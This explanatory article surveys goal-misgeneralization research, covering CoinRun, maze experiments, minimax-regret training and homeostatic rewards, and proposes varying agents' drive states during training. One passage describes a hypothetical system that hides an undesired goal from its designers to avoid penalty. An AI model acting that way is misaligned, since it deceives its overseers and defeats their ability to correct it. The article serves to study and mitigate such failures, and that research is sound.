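# Varying an agent's drive states during training to reduce goal misgeneralization

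## Background: rewards, unintended goals and internal needs

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an *agent*, acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. An agent can learn a goal that merely coincided with reward during training. In a new situation, it then uses its skills to pursue that goal instead of the one its designers trained it for. This failure is known as goal misgeneralization. One possible remedy, inspired by how hunger and thirst change what animals want, is to vary what the agent needs or wants during training, so that no single feature of its surroundings always leads to reward.

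### How reward shapes an agent

At each step the agent faces a *state*, which is the situation as far as the agent can observe it. In a video game, that might be the pixels on the screen. The agent takes an *action*, such as moving left, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward, which is often zero. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a single attempt at a level. The *policy* is the learned rule, today usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to actions.

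What the agent learns to maximize is the total reward over time. Researchers usually discount later rewards, so that from time $t$ the total is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A *value estimate* is a learned guess at this total from a given state. A square on a board may pay nothing itself and still have a high value, because food lies two steps beyond it. Many training methods learn a policy and a value estimate side by side, and use the value estimate to judge which actions turned out better than expected.

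Value learning propagates reward back to earlier states, so any feature that reliably comes shortly before reward acquires a high value estimate, whether or not it helps cause the reward. For example, a landmark that always stands beside food will acquire a high estimate. That estimate is correct as long as the landmark stays there, so training has no error to fix. The reward function changes the policy only during training, and the finished agent runs without it.

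### Goal misgeneralization

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the agent on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin and reaching the end therefore earn the same reward in every training level.

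Reaching the coin is the *intended goal* here, meaning the outcome the training reward is given for. Reaching the end is a *proxy goal*, which earns about the same reward in training but diverges from the intended goal elsewhere. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) places both in the training-compatible goal set, the set of reward functions that fit the trained agent's actions in the states it visited during training. No amount of watching the agent play its training levels will reveal which of the two it has learned.

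Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for an agent that goes *out-of-distribution*, that is, into situations unlike those in training. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if it now earns little reward because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, the behaviour must be consistent with some other goal, but the system need not represent that goal internally or desire it. The system must also still be able to do the intended task in the new setting, which means that a little further tuning would teach it the task far faster than learning from scratch.

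That requirement separates goal misgeneralization from plain loss of skill, and Shah and colleagues show both in one agent. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. If they instead replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steers around every obstacle to follow that bot. It keeps following as its total reward becomes more and more negative, even though it can observe its past rewards. This competent failure earns less than incompetence would, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence causes accidents, whereas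 a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

A wrongly written reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes the classic case, in which an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners pursued the signals its reward function counted at the expense of other measures of success. Langosco and colleagues note in a footnote that the agent's score distinguishes the two problems. An agent with a badly written reward behaves in an unintended way and scores highly, whereas an agent that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. Rewriting the reward therefore doesn't help in CoinRun, where rewarding the agent for getting the coin was already correct.

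Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) extend this to much more capable systems in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. They imagine one system that does what its designers intend, and another that pursues an undesired goal but is smart enough to know that its designers would penalize it for revealing that goal. The two behave identically in training, so a correct reward could produce either.

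Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralization can arise:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
2. Some proxy goal tracks the intended goal in training, but tracks it much less well, or runs against it, in the new environment.

If the first condition isn't met, the agent tends to memorize simple sequences of moves and fails as soon as anything changes. The second follows from the agent's success in training, because whatever it was pursuing there must have gone along with reward. Langosco and colleagues say both conditions are easily met, because nearly every real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Even together, the conditions do not guarantee the failure. Whether the agent learns to pursue the proxy depends on the *inductive bias* of the network and the training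 method, meaning their tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy when it uses simpler features than the intended goal or brings reward more often along the way.

How to predict which goal an agent will pursue in new environments is still an open question. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, write that the field lacks a principled understanding of how training history determines this, and offer a predictive model for small maze worlds as a start.

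The second condition has a sharper form in work by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They sort training situations by whether the situation can expose a given proxy. A situation is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

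Here $\theta$ is the situation, $\pi$ is a policy, and $V^{R}$ and $V^{\tilde R}$ are the expected total rewards under the intended goal $R$ and the proxy $\tilde R$. Training in such a situation never discourages optimal pursuit of the proxy. In a *distinguishing* situation, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the intended goal, so training there discourages that policy. The paper's example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. The mouse can learn that the corner doesn't matter only from a maze where the cheese is somewhere else. The risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when distinguishing situations are very rare in training and very common afterwards, so a remedy has to get more of them into training.

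### Drive states

The worth of an outcome to an animal varies. *Drive States*, by Bhatia and Loewenstein, describes a *drive state* as a feeling, such as hunger or thirst, that motivates an organism toward things that generally help it survive and reproduce. Most drives are based on homeostasis, the body's tendency to hold its internal conditions steady. Bhatia and Loewenstein compare homeostasis to a thermostat, which switches on the heating or cooling when the temperature of the house differs from a chosen level, called the *set point*. For an agent, the set point is the value of an internal variable, such as energy or hydration, at which the corresponding need is fully met.

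Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, and neurons in the brain areas that process reward value fire faster at the sight or taste of food when the animal is hungry. Appetite also affects how people value other things. Bhatia and Loewenstein cite an experiment in which eating a handful of popcorn to whet the appetite raised people's ratings of food products and lowered their ratings of products unrelated to food.

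Applying this to machines takes a small change in where reward comes from. Designers ordinarily decide in advance which events to reward. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, reviewed in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), reward is the reduction in the distance between the agent's internal variables and their set points. The same mouthful of food therefore gives a hungry agent positive reward and an overfed one negative reward. The paper divides the agent's situation into an internal state, which the agent has to regulate, and an external state, which describes its location and surroundings. The two states affect each other through resources, as the agent moves around and eats what it finds, which changes its internal state.

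Here, a *drive state* is the set of internal variables that determine how much each outcome is worth to the agent at a given moment. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything.

An animal's hunger depends partly on its surroundings, because it responds to the time of day and to the sight and smell of food as well as to blood sugar. An engineer can set an artificial agent's drive independently of its surroundings.

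### The proposal

If an agent's needs change while its environment stays the same, a cue that predicted reward under one need stops predicting it under another. *Drive randomization* repeatedly samples the agent's drive state, goal or reward weights during training, independently of the environment.

Suppose a room always has food beside a blue wall and water beside a red one. An agent rewarded only for food can earn full reward with the policy "go to the blue wall". Now suppose the trainer makes the agent hungry in half of the episodes and thirsty in the other half. The old policy then earns reward only in the hungry episodes, while a policy that responds to the current need earns it in all of them, provided the agent can observe that need. The thirsty episodes are what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing situations for the proxy "go to the blue wall", and the trainer created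 them by changing the agent's need but not the room.

The example also shows a limit of varying the agent's needs. An agent that goes to the blue wall when hungry gets as much reward as one that goes to the food when hungry, because the food was always at the wall. Varying the need stops the wall from predicting reward in general, but the wall still predicts food equally well.

A trainer can vary what the agent pursues in several ways, and the evidence on them comes from different fields. One is to change the agent's internal needs, the variables already described, such as energy and hydration. Another is to change a stated goal. Here the agent has a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a description of the current goal as an input, and the trainer asks for food in one episode and water in the next. A trainer can also change the reward weights. The reward has separate components, such as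 food and water, and a *reward specification* is the set of numbers that fixes how they combine. Food might count three times as much as water at one point in training and half as much later.

All of these change which outcomes are rewarded. Needs differ from the others because the agent's own behaviour changes them. Eating ends hunger, so an agent with needs alters its own rewards as it acts, whereas a goal or a set of weights ordinarily stays fixed until the trainer draws a new one. Results on stated goals are therefore only indirect evidence about hunger.

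The established alternative, *domain randomization*, varies the surroundings by training the agent on situations sampled from a wide, fixed distribution, with different layouts, textures or object positions. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) likens it to a randomized controlled trial, because randomizing a variable removes its spurious correlations with other variables. According to the same paper, one usually cannot randomize variables at will outside a simulator, and in a complex system it is even harder to know which ones to randomize. In CoinRun, it is obvious in hindsight that the coin's position should vary, and varying it helps. Drive randomization requires less foresight, because whoever writes the reward already knows its components, but it is more limited, because it leaves all correlations in the surroundings intact.

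Beren Millidge points out in *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022) that one can always rewrite a need-dependent reward as a fixed function $r(x,u)$ of the outside state $x$ and the internal state $u$. On this reading, the reward function never changes, and drive randomization is domain randomization applied to the agent's internal state. The practical difference is that the trainer has to control the internal state rather than the outside state.

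This proposal does not appear to come from any single paper. It combines ideas from homeostatic reinforcement learning, goal-conditioned agents and the study of goal misgeneralization, and the most closely related work has different aims. Millidge's essay recommends need-dependent rewards as a guard against over-optimization, the tendency of a slightly wrong objective to produce bad outcomes when an agent optimizes it hard enough. If each success makes the next one less rewarding, the agent turns to other goals before it pursues any one of them too far. Millidge is explicit that the safety comes from this feedback loop and would remain even if the reward were a fixed function. This mechanism differs from breaking a false correlation. A companion essay, *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, takes hunger as proof that a simple outside controller can re-weight a trained agent's objectives without retraining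 it.

*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the idea of varying drives. They regard each human goal as a separate proxy for evolutionary fitness, and argue that the goals serve fitness better in balance than when one of them takes over, as in addiction. But they are concerned with an organism that holds many goals at once, and say little about what each goal attaches to during learning. On their view, hunger is itself a proxy, so borrowing it from biology calls for caution. Varying an agent's hunger could at best help it learn what a hunger-dependent reward is given for, and that reward may still be the wrong one.

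*Inner Alignment via Superpowers* also aims to reduce goal misgeneralization, but it varies the agent's abilities instead of its drives, giving it simulated advanced powers throughout training. There seems to be no published experiment that randomizes an agent's drives and then measures whether its goal misgeneralizes less. The case for drive randomization therefore has to rest on related evidence, beginning with how a proxy goal persists through training.

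## How a proxy goal survives training: CoinRun and the maze experiments

A proxy goal survives training when too few training levels separate it from the intended goal. To test how many are enough, researchers train an agent on levels where the two goals coincide, mixed with some where they differ, and then check which goal it pursues. Langosco and colleagues published the first experiments on goal misgeneralization in 2022, using small neural networks and simple video games. Researchers have since rebuilt several of these games to find out when the failure stops.

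### CoinRun

The CoinRun agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. Its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. After training, the agent faced levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. It still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

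Counting collected coins understates this failure, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. An agent that hits the coin no more often than this baseline isn't looking for it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give exact rates for a similar agent, although their baseline and scores differ from the earlier ones. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right. They think the small difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

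Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights. Their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it had been collecting coins by accident. The agent in the original experiment missed the coin less often than expected from its invisible-coin baseline, so it may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

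When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. Going by the rates from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in more than half of such levels, so it loses less than 1% of the available reward in training. This small incentive to pursue the coin was probably enough because there was no opposing incentive. In the other 98% of levels, heading for the coin earned as much as heading for the end.

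Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but over a narrower range. They placed it anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent then went for coins anywhere in a level, so training didn't have to cover all the positions used in testing.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the agent after training, using a proprietary algorithm that gets no reward information from new levels. The algorithm compared images from training with images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. After one bit of feedback on which candidate was right, the agent trained on that candidate for another 100,000 steps and then got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that pursued the average of the two candidates, without feedback, got it in 65.42%. The method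 still relies on levels where the coin is not at the end, because the two candidates can't be told apart on other levels.

### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent's policy and value estimate learned different proxies, even though they used the same underlying layers to process the image.

Langosco and colleagues first compared the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The agent had learned to assign high value to the wall that always stood beside the coin.

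They then made the end wall permeable. If the policy were also aiming for the wall, the agent would stop there or turn back after passing through. It reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, even though its value estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate had come to depend on closeness to the wall. Nothing in training forced the two to match, because no training level had anything beyond the wall.

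The mismatch matters for drive randomization because the method works by changing reward, which affects the policy partly through the value estimate. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy trained with a value estimate could pursue the wrong goal even if the estimate were correct. A trainer who varied an agent's hunger and found that its value estimates tracked food properly would still have to check where the agent goes.

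### Corners, keys and shields

In a maze game from the same paper, a mouse looks for cheese that is always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese appears somewhere else in testing, the mouse still goes to the corner. To weaken the correlation between the cheese and the corner, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

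This result is less encouraging than the one from CoinRun, where spreading the coin over a fifth of the level was enough. The two experiments used different games, networks and training algorithms, so it is hard to say why their results differ. No single amount of variation seems to work everywhere.

In Keys and Chests, the proxy is of a different kind: the agent pursues a useful means for its own sake. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so every key is worth collecting. In the test mazes, which have twice as many keys as chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent still goes out of its way to collect them all before it opens the last chest. Occasionally it spends the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent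 may have learned this proxy because it encounters keys more often than rewards.

Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in a game with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gets a reward of +1 for eating an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster, and a shield destroys the monster that runs into it. Monsters are almost always around for the first 25 steps, so shields are valuable then. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after most monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

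The short episodes contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. The agent ate some apples and received reward for them, but never for picking up a shield. The proxy goal survived training because pursuing it scored well enough.

In both games, a key is worth nothing to an agent that already has enough keys, just as food is worth little to an animal that has eaten. The training levels kept the agent's circumstances so nearly constant that it never had to learn this.

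### Colour against shape

Sometimes the goal object has two features that always appear together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

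Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The agent sees a shrunken copy of the screen, 64 pixels wide instead of 512. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared from this copy about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so the agent often could not see the line it appeared to reject.

They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained 100 agents in it, changing only the random seed. Each agent then chose between two objects in 1,000 new mazes. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, which agrees with the original result. But when they swapped the red line for a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred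 the gem, so the same training procedure had produced capable agents with different goals.

The explanation seems to be how images encode colour. The agent receives red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so it can learn to detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training doesn't require one over the other. An agent that relies on the red channel will miss a green line and go for the gem. One that relies on the green channel can detect both objects, and may then favour the familiar shape.

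This account is incomplete, since agents' preferences between a red and a green line explained only 56% of the variation in those between the gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, which is visible in just one color channel, and expected no misgeneralization. But the agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

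In a larger experiment with 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A remedy for goal misgeneralization therefore needs testing over many seeds, because if a trainer randomized an agent's drives in a single training run and got the intended goal, the result could easily be luck.

### Seeking out the levels that tell goals apart

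Moving the coin works if the trainer knows what to move and moves it often enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward, are very rare. They also tested whether a training method can find these levels and use them more often.

Their first theorem shows how a proxy can survive. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, and scale the rewards so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average reward in training is therefore close to that of the best policy, $\pi^*$:

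$$V^R(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) \geq V^R(\pi^*) - \alpha$$

In practice, training stops short of the best possible average, within some $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training can end with the proxy policy, though the theorem does not show that it will.

The proposed remedy replaces average reward with *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level $\theta$ and what the agent's policy $\pi$ actually gets there:

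$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

In *minimax-regret training*, an adversary picks the mix of levels on which the agent's expected regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret in distinguishing levels, so the adversary supplies more of them. By the second theorem, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

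Picking the levels where the agent scores worst does not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in one of their mazes, the adversary filled most of its store with levels where the mouse could not reach the cheese. No agent can score on these levels, so there is nothing to learn from them. Because they have zero regret, a regret-based adversary leaves them out.

The main experiments used three small maze games modelled on the earlier ones, with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from 0.001% to 10%, plus runs with none and with nothing else. Ordinary domain randomization needed the following shares to avoid goal misgeneralization:

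| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these games. The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish in six channels and the cheese in one. With the dish in a single channel, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares, but adding channels for the dish made it much more likely to fail.

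The researchers tested two practical versions of the adversary. Both store levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. The simpler one, PLR⊥, only replays levels it has already drawn, while ACCEL also makes edited copies. Since the best possible score in a level is usually unknown, both can estimate regret by comparing the agent's current average score with the highest it has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also ran both methods with exact regret values, which they calculated by solving each maze.

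In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalized correctly at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares, while domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three games at every share above zero. Training longer with domain randomization was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization at a 0.1% share gradually recovered when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

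The method has several weaknesses:

- **Bad estimates of regret.** In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce, so its best score so far can be well below what is possible, and the estimate makes the level look less useful than it is.
- **No distinguishing levels to start from.** Replaying levels can't help if none of them separates the proxy from the goal. ACCEL succeeded even then if its edits could move the cheese, but in that case the designer has already chosen the right thing to vary.
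- **Blind spots.** Some trained agents still failed when the cheese was in particular positions, even though they found it in most others.

Regret also depends on the reward function. If the reward is wrong in the unusual levels that the adversary favours, the agent will train heavily on the mistake.

All of these remedies separate the proxy from the goal by changing the environment. They move the coin or the cheese, change the number of keys, or let the episode run until the monsters are gone. They don't change what the agent is rewarded for, since the coin gives a reward of 10 wherever it is and keys never give any.

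Varying the agent's need could solve the problem of rare levels for some proxies. If the need counts as part of the level, the first theorem applies to it too, and the trainer sets $\alpha$ directly. In the earlier blue wall example, making the agent thirsty in half of the episodes sets $\alpha$ to about a half, and nobody has to find an unusual maze.

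## How a drive state determines reward, and how it can be varied

Making an agent thirsty in half of its episodes requires a rule that turns thirst into reward. The standard rule comes from two papers on animal motivation by Keramati and Gutkin. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) introduced it, and *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) worked out more of its consequences. Designers of artificial agents have since taken up the idea, and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also describes reward as depending on the homeostatic status of internal states.

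### From needs to reward

The agent's internal state at time $t$ is a list of numbers, $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$, such as its energy, hydration and temperature. Each variable has a set point, and together these form the ideal state $H^*$. The *drive* is a measure of how far the agent is from that ideal:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}$$

With $m = n = 2$, this is straight-line distance. Other exponents change how quickly the drive grows as a need gets worse and how different needs interact.

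When the agent eats or drinks, the outcome $K_t$ adds some amount to each internal variable. The reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

Take an agent with a single variable, energy, whose set point is 10. With $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, its drive is $(10 - h)^2$. A meal adds 2 units of energy.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
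| 4 | 36 | 16 | +20 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

At an energy of 9, the meal takes the agent from one unit below its set point to one unit above, so the reward is zero. At 10, the same meal takes the agent from its set point to two units above, so the reward is negative.

Some older models multiply the size of the outcome by the level of deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that this is a linear approximation to their rule. In the example, the approximation gives $4(10 - h)$, or +24, +4 and 0 for the three meals, and each value is 4 too high. An agent trained on the approximation would have no reason to refuse food at its set point.

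When an agent has more than one need, the exponents also determine whether one need affects the reward for satisfying another. If $m = 1$, the needs add up, and thirst has no effect on what a meal is worth. If $n > m > 1$, a strong need reduces the reward for satisfying a different one, which Keramati and Gutkin compare to not playing chess on an empty stomach. Suppose $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. For an agent with an energy of 4 and no thirst, the meal is still worth 20. If the agent is also 6 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 11.5. A trainer who randomizes thirst under this rule therefore also changes the reward for food.

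### What maximizing this reward achieves

An agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its drive as low as possible over time, provided that it discounts the future. For a run of $w$ steps that ends at the set point, the two totals are linked by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1 - \gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

In the proof, each intermediate drive level counts twice, once as a loss when the agent reaches it and once as a gain when the agent leaves it. The gain comes one step later, so it is multiplied by $\gamma$, leaving a fraction $1 - \gamma$ of the loss. Because the starting drive $D(H_0)$ is the same for every path and the final drive is zero, the path with the highest discounted reward must also have the lowest discounted drive.

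If the agent in the example starts at 4 and eats three meals in a row, it earns rewards of 20, 12 and 4, a total of 36. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is 34.04. Waiting one step before eating lowers this to 30.64, because the agent stays hungry for longer. Without discounting, both plans total 36. The total then depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so a route through near-starvation earns the same total as a direct one.

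The result assumes fixed set points, an agent that fully observes its internal state, and a reward that reflects an outcome's actual effect on the body. Animals find food rewarding as soon as they taste it, long before they digest it, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals estimate the effect from taste. The result holds only if that estimate is unbiased, which it is not for saccharin. A trainer using a simulator can avoid this problem by calculating the effect exactly.

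Another limitation of the original theory is that the internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) let the internal variables drift and show that the equivalence still holds in continuous time. Their agent's internal state changes through the body's own processes, the agent's actions, the passage of time and random disturbances.

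None of this prevents an agent from learning a proxy goal. The theorem describes the best policy for the reward, but the agent may learn a different policy that scores nearly as well in training.

Millidge recommends this kind of reward for a different purpose, curbing over-optimization. Pihlakas similarly argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that an agent with a target of 100 paperclips will make about that many and then rest. Byrnes objects, in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, that a mildly optimizing agent may build a strongly optimizing one or become one. Pihlakas replies that homeostasis is only one of several properties a safe agent needs. This remedy is separate from drive randomization because it limits how hard an agent pursues a goal without affecting which goal it learns. A mouse that wants to visit the corner of its maze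 once a day still has the wrong goal, even though that goal is bounded. Drive randomization also doesn't require bounded rewards, since a trainer can randomize the weights on rewards that never run out.

### Ways to vary a drive

An agent with needs will experience different drive states even if the trainer randomizes nothing. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues trained agents on a grid with four resources. Every agent started in the centre with all four internal levels at 0.5 and all set points at 5. Each level fell by 0.004 per step, and training was a single run of 30,000 steps.

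In a run like this, the agent's needs depend on where it has been. Its energy is low when it has spent a long time away from food, so hunger goes along with being in certain places. Drawing the drive independently of the surroundings avoids such correlations, and there are at least five things to draw:

| What varies | What the trainer samples | How often | What the agent should observe |
|---|---|---|---|
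| Starting levels | The first value of each internal variable | Once per episode | Its current levels |
| Set points | The target for each variable | Once per episode | The gap between each level and its target |
| Depletion rates | How much each variable falls per step | Once per episode | The rates, or its levels over time |
| Sudden perturbations | A variable, its new value and the moment of change | At random times within an episode | Its current levels |
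| Reward weights | How much each reward component counts | Once per episode | The weights |

The schedules in the table are natural choices for training in episodes, but the experiments described here don't compare them with alternatives.

Random starting levels are the simplest to add, because the trainer only has to change a few numbers at the start of an episode. But their effect wears off during the episode. An agent that has learned to regulate its levels soon brings them close to their set points, then stays in much the same drive state. At the depletion rate Dulberg and colleagues used, a full level would take 1,250 steps to run out. Shorter episodes would keep more of the variation, but they can leave out situations that arise only later, as happened with the shields in the game from Shah and colleagues.

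Raising a set point changes the reward for a single meal in the same way as lowering the agent's level, because only the gap between them matters. If the set point rises from 10 to 13, an agent with an energy of 10 becomes as hungry as one at 7 was before. The higher set point lasts, unlike a low starting level, so the agent has to settle at a higher level from then on. Dulberg and colleagues found that their standard agent could learn to reach a range of set points, although it tended to stop slightly short. Each agent kept the same set points throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single agent can handle set points that change.

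Whether the agent can detect a shifted set point depends on its inputs. Laurencon and colleagues' agent senses only the gap between each level and its set point, so it would detect the change immediately. Dulberg and colleagues' agents receive the levels themselves. If their set points moved, the same levels would call for different actions, but the agents could not determine from their inputs which actions to take.

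Changing the depletion rate alters how soon the agent will need its next meal, and so how far from food it can safely go, but leaves the reward for a given meal at a given energy level unchanged. In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023), three simulated robots with different rates of energy consumption learned to behave in drastically different ways, even when they had the same experiences. This suggests that the rate is worth varying, although here too each robot had only one rate. An agent can't tell how quickly its energy is falling from a single reading, so it needs either a memory of earlier readings or the rate as an input.

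Dulberg and colleagues also tested a sudden change halfway through training, when they fixed one of the four internal levels at 20, a value the agent had never encountered. The standard agent, which learned from a single reward for all four needs, then did much worse at maintaining the other three and showed no clear recovery. A modular agent, which had a separate network and reward for each need and chose actions by adding up the networks' value estimates, coped well.

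The researchers present this as a test of robustness to unfamiliar situations, but their reward formula may also explain the failure. They used $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, so a need stuck 15 units from its set point dominates the total drive. Correcting another level that is one unit too low would normally earn a reward of 1, but it earns about 0.002 when the fourth level is stuck at 20. The standard agent therefore had almost no incentive to meet its other needs, while the modular agent's separate rewards were unaffected. A trainer who samples extreme drive states could cause the same problem, and should check that the other rewards remain large enough to learn from.

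Perturbations during training also distort the reward. If the trainer suddenly lowers the energy of the agent in the earlier example from 10 to 4, its drive rises by 36, and the formula assigns a penalty of 36 to whatever the agent was doing at the time. Treating the jump as the start of a new episode avoids this.

Reward weights need no internal variables, so they are easy to apply to tasks that have nothing to do with bodies. Under the linear approximation, hunger is a weight on food, so a high food weight resembles a hunger that eating never relieves. There are specific methods for training one policy under many weights, including relabelling.

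### Why the agent has to observe its drive

Suppose the agent's energy is equally likely to be 4 or 10 when it comes across a meal, and nothing it observes indicates which. Eating the meal earns +20 at energy 4 and −4 at energy 10. To the agent, the meal is worth 8 on average, with random noise of 12 in either direction, so its best policy is always to eat. An agent that can sense its energy will eat only at 4, and earns 10 on average.

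Randomizing a hidden drive is equivalent to training on a fixed reward, the average over all the drive states, with noise added. In the room with food at the blue wall and water at the red one, suppose the agent has time to visit only one wall. If it can't tell whether it is hungry or thirsty, either wall gives a reward half of the time. Always going to the blue wall is then as good as any other policy, so training doesn't discourage it.

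An agent with memory can work out its drive without a signal if the drive stays the same for long enough. For example, if it visits the blue wall and gets no reward, it could infer that it is thirsty and go to the red wall next. This works only if the agent can observe its rewards or some other effect of what it consumes.

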